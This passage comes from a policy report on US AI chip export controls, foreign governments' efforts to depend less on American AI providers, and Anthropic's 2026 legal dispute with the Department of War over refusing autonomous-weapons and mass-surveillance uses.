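5. The first company meets the security standards and becomes a national validated end user. It can now buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, and these do not count towards India's cap.
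6. A trusted American cloud provider builds its own data centre in India. Its chips do not count towards the cap either.

The cap therefore limited large purchases by companies that had not passed the security checks, and India as a whole could have had many more chips. The rule also offered more to companies than to governments. India's agreement raised its cap by 50,000 chips, while a single trusted Indian company could buy more than six times that number.

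The exemption for small orders was a weakness. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out that a buyer could set up several shell companies and order chips through each. Thirty such companies could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, more than India's original cap. The two writers suggested lowering the exemption's threshold to about 300 chips and then doubling it each year for three years.

### Why the Commerce Department withdrew the rule

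The Commerce Department announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule's burdensome requirements would have held back American innovation, and giving dozens of countries "second-tier status" would have damaged relations with them.

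The complaint about status had some merit. India and Israel objected to being left out of the favoured group, which also excluded Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Governments could negotiate a higher cap, but the rule set out no way to join the group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to admit the whole European Union and tell other governments that they could earn a place.

They would have kept the tier system, however. They warned that without it, whenever Washington restricted a new set of countries, smugglers would move to others, perhaps India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America. By November 2026, the Bureau's list of countries at high risk of diversion included Brazil.

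The department promised a replacement but took 18 months to repeal the rule formally. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied. The repeal also removed the rule's control on model weights. Washington can still restrict a particular model by order, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

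### What an export deal should require

Without national caps, the terms of each deal matter more. IFP wants the Commerce Department to set basic security requirements for any export package that gives a foreign country direct access to a large amount of computing power. CNAS would adjust the requirements to a company's place in the AI stack, so a farming app developer would have fewer duties than a data centre operator.

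| Condition | What the operator would do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Vet staff, control entry and keep the chips at the approved site | Inspect the site, compare serial numbers with shipping records and verify the chips' location |
| Checks on customers | Identify customers and their owners, and refuse prohibited uses | Audit customer files against company registers and lists of restricted firms |
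| Limits on remote access | Restrict computing power for customers linked to China | Examine records of who used how many chips, and for how long |
| Safeguards for model weights | Encrypt the weights and limit who can reach them | Review access logs and hire specialists to try to break in |
| Reporting | Keep records and tell the Bureau about resales, changes of ownership or suspected diversion | Compare the reports with the seller's records and make unannounced visits |
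| A right to stop supply | Accept terms under which the supplier can suspend service or deliveries | Read the contract and test a suspension on a trial account |

A chip's location is among the easier things to check. IFP notes that Nvidia has already built location verification into its Blackwell generation. One way to verify location is to time a chip's reply to a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. But this does not show who is using the chip over a network.

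Inspectors need the operator's records to check on customers, and a customer can hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller. A customer can also divide its work among several data centres, so the November 2026 rule adds together the computing power that linked data centres supply. If the providers are not linked, however, each may see only a small customer.

Theft of model weights is especially hard to detect, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. A clean access log is evidence against theft only if the thief could not have altered it. IFP recommends confidential computing, which uses chip features to protect data while it is being processed. This could let a foreign customer run a model in its own building without being able to read the weights.

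Inspectors also need to know who is responsible. One company may own a data centre while others own the chips and handle security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* told the chips' owner to apply for trusted status and said that the others might have to give written assurances. Even if a contract promises American officials access to a foreign site, they may still need the host government's permission to enter. Governments therefore have good reason to negotiate inspections before the chips arrive.

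The right to stop supply has more effect when the supplier operates the equipment. An American cloud provider can close a customer's account. A company that has sold chips outright can refuse new deliveries and support, but the chips already delivered will probably keep working. IFP therefore prefers American-operated cloud services for countries that are not close allies. Those countries may prefer to own the chips because that would make them harder to cut off.

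### What controls cost American companies

Critics argue that controls weaken the companies on which America's lead depends. Bloomfield and Gordon cite Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls had reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. That figure reflects the profits investors expected the companies to lose and does not measure how much research they cut.

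Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) studied research more directly, using an economic model based on trade and patent citations. They found that American controls slow technological progress in both China and the United States, because China learns less from abroad and American companies spend less on research.

Export controls can cost firms more than the restricted sales. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, found that American firms affected by the 2014 controls on exports to Russia also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. These wider losses may be smaller for AI chip makers, because they have many other eager customers.

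Slow licensing adds to the cost. In a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, CSIS found that 56% had waited more than 180 days on average for a licence decision, and 54% had lost business because of delays. The government could reduce these losses by hiring more licensing officers, without weakening the controls.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that when the US government controls an emerging technology, the law requires it to weigh the effect on the technology's development in the United States, foreign progress, and the control's likely effectiveness. Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when officials run them efficiently.

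Bloomfield and Gordon want stricter controls paired with research tax credits for the affected industries, to compensate for the damage to research. In 1960 the government paid for 65% of American research and development and was a major buyer of new technology, so companies had good reason not to fight its controls. By 2024 its share of research funding was 19%. Businesses paid for 75%, and some of them relied heavily on Chinese customers. Bloomfield and Gordon blame the companies' lobbying for the repeated tightening and loosening of controls, which gives China periods when it can stock up legally.

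Suppose a new chip would cost $1 billion to develop and earn $1.1 billion before that cost is deducted. Without Chinese customers it would earn only $900 million, so the company would drop the project. A 20% tax credit would reduce the development cost to $800 million and restore the original profit of $100 million.

One objection is that chip makers can already sell everything they produce. CNAS researchers wrote in 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China will probably go to another buyer instead. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that lost sales may not reduce output in the short run, but reply that companies plan their research around the market they expect years from now.

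They also partly accept the complaint that the credits would be a handout to some of the world's richest companies, but answer that the government can design the credits to reward additional research instead of simply raising profits. That design would limit the political benefit they hope for. Once a company has paid to develop a chip, a credit for future research does not replace the money it could make by selling that chip to China, so Nvidia could accept the credit and keep lobbying for the sales.

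## The case for depending less on foreign AI companies

Whether the United States promotes or restricts AI exports, Washington makes the final decision, and many foreign governments object. An American company cannot promise that its government will let it serve foreign customers. This worry grew in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models. A few days later, at the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron warned that European economies and the AI companies themselves could suffer if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". TechCrunch reported his remarks in *World leaders want American AI* and said that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had voiced similar concerns.

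Few of these governments want to stop buying. At the same summit, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington because "the potential of these new technologies should be available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that Canada's data sovereignty is at risk if another country claims legal control over data stored there. Chatham House also reports that South Korea's lead AI strategist wants control of the whole AI stack, to escape the "neo-imperialism" of the US-China technology race.

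The European Union has tried and failed to get a guarantee of access to advanced American chips and models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, recounts that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, made this his main request when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains, and that he did not get even an informal promise.

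### How American law reaches foreign customers

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company stores abroad. The central provision, in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, requires providers of electronic communication or "remote computing" services to hand over messages and customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are stored. A company that runs an AI model for customers over the internet probably counts as a remote computing service. Keeping a Canadian ministry's files on a server in Toronto does little to protect them from American demands if Microsoft controls the server.

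The Act limits officials' access to data. Under *18 U.S. Code § 2703*, they need a warrant for the contents of communications that have been in storage for 180 days or less. The US Department of Justice's copy of the *CLOUD Act* (2019) also acknowledges that a demand may conflict with foreign law, and presents agreements between governments as a way to resolve such conflicts. Britain and Australia have these agreements with the United States. But an American court still issues the warrant, and the government whose files are sought may never learn of it.

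Customers can encrypt stored files and keep the keys themselves. Encryption protects them less when they use AI, because most systems have to decrypt a question before the model can answer it. Confidential computing can restore some of that protection.

Under export controls, Washington can revoke chip licences. It can also restrict a model that customers are already using, as it did with the June order. Sanctions can be much narrower, and may affect just one person in an organisation that can still buy American services.

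### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The order, published on GovInfo, prohibited providing "funds, goods, or services" to sanctioned people, even under existing contracts. The court used Microsoft's email, and in May the Associated Press reported that the company had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

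Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the International Criminal Court (ICC) throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, also denied a suspension, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further, telling British MPs that "It was the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction", according to evidence published in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). When an MP suggested that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward answered "We did", and added that the court could switch its own users on and off.

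These versions of events conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft denies cutting off the court but agrees that Khan was disconnected after the sanctions. The remaining dispute is over who closed his account, and the court had little choice. If the court had refused to close it, Microsoft would have had to cut Khan off itself, obtain an exemption or risk breaking American law.

Bert Hubert, a Dutch software expert, complained in NL Times that Microsoft had promised only weeks earlier that this would never happen. The court later decided to stop using Microsoft. However, Benjamin Thorne, an expert on international criminal law, warned in the University of Reading's *ICC stops use of Microsoft* that the court's evidence platform also operates in partnership with Microsoft and might still be exposed. A system that holds years of evidence is harder to move to another provider than email.

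### What companies sell as "sovereign" AI

American companies have responded to these fears with products of their own. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed the main ones, from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They searched company announcements and press reports for projects that the companies presented as serving sovereignty. They counted an Nvidia project, for example, only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory". By June 2026 they had found such projects in 25 countries, along with 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives.

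This method is better at recording what companies promise than what they deliver. The researchers did not test whether any customer could keep its system running after a cut-off. HAI has received money from several companies in the survey, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one author consults for Google. But the funders would not have chosen the survey's conclusion that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them.

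Nvidia sells complete AI factories that a national telecoms company can own and run at home, but the company would then be locked in to Nvidia's CUDA software. Buyers also need the US government's permission. US controls on Nvidia chips badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

OpenAI's customers get access to a localised ChatGPT but cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. They also depend on OpenAI's business plans. For example, the company shelved its Stargate data centre project in Britain without any government telling it to.

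The three cloud companies sell several degrees of separation:

- In the most common arrangement, the American company runs the cloud and adds controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds. Microsoft and AWS also promise to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that this amounts to admitting that US law still applies to them.
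- A local company can run the cloud with American technology. S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defence company Thales, does this with Google's. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud has only EU residents as staff, but AWS owns it, so it offers less legal protection.
- Some clouds run entirely separately from the supplier's network, and a few have no internet connection at all. They offer the best protection against a shut-off. Most serve defence and intelligence agencies, so outsiders can rarely check how separate they are.

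A ministry that moves from the first arrangement to the second gains real legal protection, but still needs the American company's software. If it switches from Microsoft to Google, its supplier is still subject to American law. Local suppliers are only a partial solution, because every one that Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed relied on something important from abroad, such as Nvidia's chip designs, chips made in Taiwan or another developer's model.

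### A national data centre, layer by layer

Suppose a state-owned company in Brazil builds a data centre for public services. It buys Nvidia chips and Microsoft's cloud software, which stays connected to Microsoft. OpenAI runs one of its models there, and the state-owned company has also downloaded an open-weight model.

| Layer | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
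| Building, power and network links | The operator and the Brazilian government | The same two, and American inspectors if Brazil admits them | The operator |
| Chips | The operator; Washington can block new deliveries, but installed chips will probably keep working | Nvidia; the operator can test only how they perform | Nvidia, through updates that the operator can refuse |
| Cloud software | Microsoft, by choice or on US orders | Microsoft; the operator sees what the contract allows | Microsoft |
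| Stored data | Whoever controls the accounts or the encryption keys | The operator, and US authorities with a warrant if Microsoft can decrypt the data | The operator |
| OpenAI's model | OpenAI, by choice or on US orders | OpenAI; the operator can test only its answers | OpenAI; the operator can customise it within limits |
| Open-weight model | The operator | The operator, though the training data may be secret | The operator |
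| Local applications | The operator, or anyone who can stop a layer they need | The local developer | The local developer |

If Washington banned AI services to Brazil, OpenAI's model could stop the same day, along with every application that relied on it. The connected cloud might stop too. The chips would still work, so engineers could install other cloud software and move the applications to the open-weight model. That could take weeks or months, and only a country with enough skilled engineers could do it. A framework from FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), therefore treats education and research as a layer of the AI stack, alongside computing and energy.

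Brazil could prepare by buying a version of the cloud that works without a connection, such as Microsoft's Azure Local. Milward told MPs that it can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload", so Brazil would still need a replacement but would have time to find one.

A warrant could expose a ministry's files without interrupting any service, and Brazil might not notice. Using an open-weight model would not prevent this if the model ran on a cloud that Microsoft could read. Brazil would need to hold its own encryption keys or have a local company run the cloud.

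A ban on access to a foreign hosted model could disrupt public services within hours, while a ban on new chips would take years to have its full effect. This suggests that a commentary in Fortune (2025) went too far in arguing that sovereignty at the top of the stack is "symbolic if the foundations remain foreign", although foreign chips do leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers. Governments with little money should probably reduce their dependence on hosted models first.

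### Ways to depend less

Building its own model gives a government the most say over the model's training and behaviour, but it is also the most expensive choice. South Korea announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI in 2025, and chose five teams to build national models with public money and computing power. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported that the June order prompted proposals in India for a $5 billion annual fund. The five largest American AI infrastructure developers have committed more than 130 times that amount for 2026 alone. India is unlikely to match their best models, but a smaller model that works well in Indian languages could still be worth building.

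Open-weight models cost much less, and nobody can take back a copy that a government has already downloaded. But the developer may not release the next version openly, and running a large model for millions of people still takes many chips. Many of the strongest open models also come from China, which creates another foreign dependence.

Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need a frontier model. An open model can probably answer routine questions about tax forms. Defending a power grid from hackers who have the best models is harder, and the EU itself has sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity.

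Using several suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them, but the buyer has to pay for extra contracts, staff training and software that works with each. It must also check which government each supplier answers to, since a single US government order could stop Microsoft, Google and AWS together. Saudi Arabia has spread its risk more widely by investing in its own Arabic models and using Huawei's cloud business to support some government work. This reduces its dependence on the United States, but may make American officials less willing to license advanced chips.

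Countries could also buy together. Stanford's Program describes a possible "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, for countries that want to avoid relying on either the United States or China. The members would have to agree on common standards, so that a supplier could sell the same product to all of them. Each would be tempted to leave if Washington offered it a better separate deal. The EU and Canada have been planning a partnership that would strengthen their bargaining position, according to Reiners. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the G7 leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", but his company would lose customers if they did.

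### France and Mistral

France wants to depend less on American AI, and it promotes the French AI company Mistral much as Washington promotes American companies. In a television interview in February 2025, Macron told viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. That May, France's state investment bank joined Mistral, Nvidia and an Emirati state-backed fund in planning a large data centre campus near Paris. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was also among the 12 technology leaders at the 2026 G7 summit, though this is weaker evidence of favour because the organisers wanted a company from every member country.

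A Belgian or Moroccan ministry that used a model on Mistral's servers would depend on a French company and on French policy. France has not ordered Mistral to cut off a foreign customer, but customers would have to trust France not to, as France now has to trust the United States. German agencies already face a similar choice between American and French suppliers. Germany's domestic intelligence service is adopting software from ChapsVision, a French rival to America's Palantir, according to *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit*.

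France can answer that Mistral releases many of its models with open weights, so customers can run them without relying on Mistral or France. This is a good answer for those models, but it does not cover Mistral's closed models or the computing power it sells. Mistral also trains on Nvidia chips, so its customers are still exposed to American export policy.

### What buyers and hosts can bargain with

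Critics of sovereign AI reply that no middle-sized country can afford every part of the AI stack. Chatham House considers fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain. Britain's plan combines publicly owned computing power with private data centres in the country and capacity abroad. Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around allies* describes the approach Washington seems to prefer, in which each ally specialises in something the others need. Specialising would save money, but an ally that chose industrial software, for example, would still need someone else's frontier models.

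Reiners thinks the fear of a kill switch is overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), with export controls the only tool available. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without making its most profitable companies shut off their own services. Milward similarly argued that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it willingly cut off customers. Both arguments give good reason to think that a deliberate, lasting cut-off of a close ally is unlikely. They are less reassuring about mistakes or narrow sanctions, which could still leave a hospital without its AI system for two weeks, even if nobody meant to harm it.

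Buyers also have some power. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) describes Europe as both a vast market and a co-producer of American technology. Other countries have cheap energy, critical minerals or valuable data. The United Arab Emirates used its money and electricity to attract OpenAI's first Stargate project outside the United States.

Europe's experience with Pax Silica suggests that such leverage has limits. France held up EU membership until it received informal guarantees that Europe would not have to copy American chip controls, for instance on the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. This protected Europe's exports but did not secure its access to American AI. Stanford's Program adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because the companies it threatens will look for other suppliers or markets. European governments are still bargaining.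 In November 2026, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported a new dispute over how closely they should join an American-led effort.

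## Whether an AI company may refuse its own government

Foreign governments worry that Washington can stop an American company from serving them, but a company can also refuse Washington's terms, as Anthropic did in early 2026. The Department of War wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow two uses, and the department responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

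The dispute was between two views. One is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country uses a strategic technology. The other is that a company must be able to refuse uses it judges unsafe, because it knows its model's limits and because nobody can rely on a promise that the state can cancel.

### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the most detailed public account of what followed. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. That July the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

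The companies that ran those platforms had to accept a usage policy that was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human in control. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered, so it had to trust the department to follow the policy. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in force.

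In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's contracts for AI services.

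Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

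### The "supply-chain risk" designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

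Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei accepted in a public statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said the two uses should stay out of Anthropic's contracts. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

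Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this complaint to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

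More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet Michael kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked note to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the note in a statement from Anthropic.

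Two contracts that ban mass surveillance can prohibit different things. If a clause bans only what is already illegal, it adds almost nothing to a contract that permits "all lawful uses". A clause that also stops an agency from buying location data on millions of people and analysing it with AI could add a great deal, because some such purchases are legal. A ban's effect also depends on who decides whether a project counts as mass surveillance.

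Less is public about what other suppliers accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Because his January order covered every new AI contract, companies that signed later presumably agreed to allow any lawful use.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
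|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it. She also found that Hegseth's ban on all business between the company and military contractors went beyond what the law allowed. Her ruling left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

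The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed military needs during an active conflict against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the company's good intentions made no difference, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training rather than a hidden switch, but reasoned that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

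Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that it covers deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts largely agree on the 2010 law. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law's narrower definition. They disagree about why the government acted. Lin relied on Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and on Michael's complaints about the press. She also noted that the department had accepted similar restrictions for two years. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. As the government pointed out, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, which supports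 that view. The government probably had both motives. But if refusing a term is enough to justify the label, keeping quiet about the refusal would not protect a company.

After Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the 2018 law did remain in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.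 The request was still pending in late November.

The label can also lead customers to leave Anthropic when the law does not require them to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### The argument for public authority

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, who wrote the brief, argued in a statement from the institute that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

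The main argument against letting an AI company refuse its government is that the government is more accountable. Voters can replace a president, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and courts can stop an illegal programme. Nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a future owner of the company could rewrite its usage policy for worse reasons than his. If another AI company refused to let its model help defend Taiwan because it hoped to sell more in China, many people who sympathise with Anthropic would want the government to overrule that company.

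The military also differs from an ordinary buyer because its operations depend on its suppliers. If a company can refuse one use, a commander may wonder what it will refuse next. Michael said that Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions to its limits, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to get one. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Anthropic replied that its limits concerned broad types of use and gave it no part in operational decisions.

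These are good reasons for the department to reject a clause it dislikes and buy from another company. Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do so, and repeatedly offered to help it switch. The same reasons give less support for punishing Anthropic after it has declined the business, and Thayer agrees that it may decline.

### The argument for a right to refuse

While training and testing a model, developers learn things that a buyer may not discover until something goes wrong. Amodei told the department that his proposed limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing its military expertise. Developers should be able to refuse on such grounds, just as engineers should be able to tell the army that a bridge cannot carry tanks and refuse to certify it.

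A second reason is that other people rely on the company's usage policy. It is partly a promise to people who never sign it, including citizens whom an agency might watch, and it also reassures employees and other customers. If officials can cancel a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient, those people have no reason to believe it. A foreign ministry considering buying Claude would also want to know whether Anthropic's rules survive pressure from Washington.

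The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups supporting Anthropic argue in their *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices for Claude, including its safeguards, as expression. On this view, the government may choose a different product, but it may not use threats to make a company redesign its own.

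The company can break its promises too. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations, though no court or new law forced it to. Its refusal is therefore good evidence that it would hold to those two limits under pressure, but little evidence that it would keep the rest of its usage policy. An outside body with the power to object to changes would make the promise more credible.

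### The directive of 5 June 2026

Three months after the designation, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which covers the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other parts of government with a national security role. It requires them to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the directive's policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

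The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as requiring the government to drop companies that repeatedly limit its use of their AI. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads it similarly. The memorandum's text is less definite, because it never mentions usage policies. A remote off switch would clearly let a company prevent use, but a contract clause may not, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own. An agency could reply that a supplier with the right to sue or end the contract can still interrupt a mission.

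A small company whose model analyses satellite images might want a contract clause against using the model to select targets without human approval. If it has not yet signed a contract, the Department of War can turn it down, as it could before the directive. A single request is hardly a "pattern" of conduct. If the clause is already in several contracts and the company keeps refusing to remove it, agencies may now conclude that they must end them all. A larger contractor that uses the model might have to find another supplier. Agencies can end a contract "for convenience", which normally means paying for work already done, or "for default", which treats the company as having failed and can damage its chances of winning other work.

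An agency that cannot manage without the model could use an exception to keep it for a year while looking for a replacement. This gives a company with a unique product some temporary bargaining power. The September ruling adds a more serious threat, because the department might designate the company a supply-chain risk as well as end its contracts.

The directive does forbid agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires them to choose systems that are reliable and controllable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, dismisses the references to privacy and constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The reliability requirement may be more useful to the satellite company. Instead of asking for a clause, the company could give the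 agency test results showing how often the model mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher. The agency would still make the decision, but it would find the evidence harder to ignore.

### Whether a lawful use is a safe one

Laws rarely specify how accurate an AI model must be, and a legal project can do a lot of harm if the model makes mistakes. Suppose an agency lawfully searches the records of 100 million people for 1,000 who are planning attacks. If the model wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will produce about 100,000 false suspects, or at least 100 for each real one. Some of the innocent people might lose jobs or be unable to travel before anyone corrected the error.

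The company should not necessarily have the last word on safety. It knows the model but may know little about a classified mission. The department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department uses it. They can check whether it works with real sensors and trained operators, which Anthropic may have no way of doing. If Anthropic refuses a use because its models are unreliable, it should stop refusing if later models become reliable enough. The two sides could have agreed in advance on the tests Claude would have to pass before it controlled a weapon.

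Surveillance is different because better models could make it more dangerous. An unreliable system for tracking a government's critics would at least miss some of them. Anthropic's technical knowledge gives it little authority here, since its main objection concerns democracy and gaps in the law. But the government's claim to authority is also weaker, because it rests on elections, which officials can make less fair by monitoring journalists and opposition parties. Congress could settle much of this by deciding which kinds of AI surveillance to allow, which would be better than leaving it to Hegseth or Amodei.

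### Refusing when a competitor accepts

After Anthropic refused, the department could still buy AI for the two uses from any other supplier that would allow them. But the refusal delayed the department, since contractors had to find and test replacements. It also started a public argument about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting it.

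How much a refusal achieves depends on how far ahead of its competitors the company is. In April 2026, weeks after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. A court injunction had suspended his order by then, but nothing obliged the agencies to choose Anthropic. They evidently thought Mythos offered something they could not easily get elsewhere.

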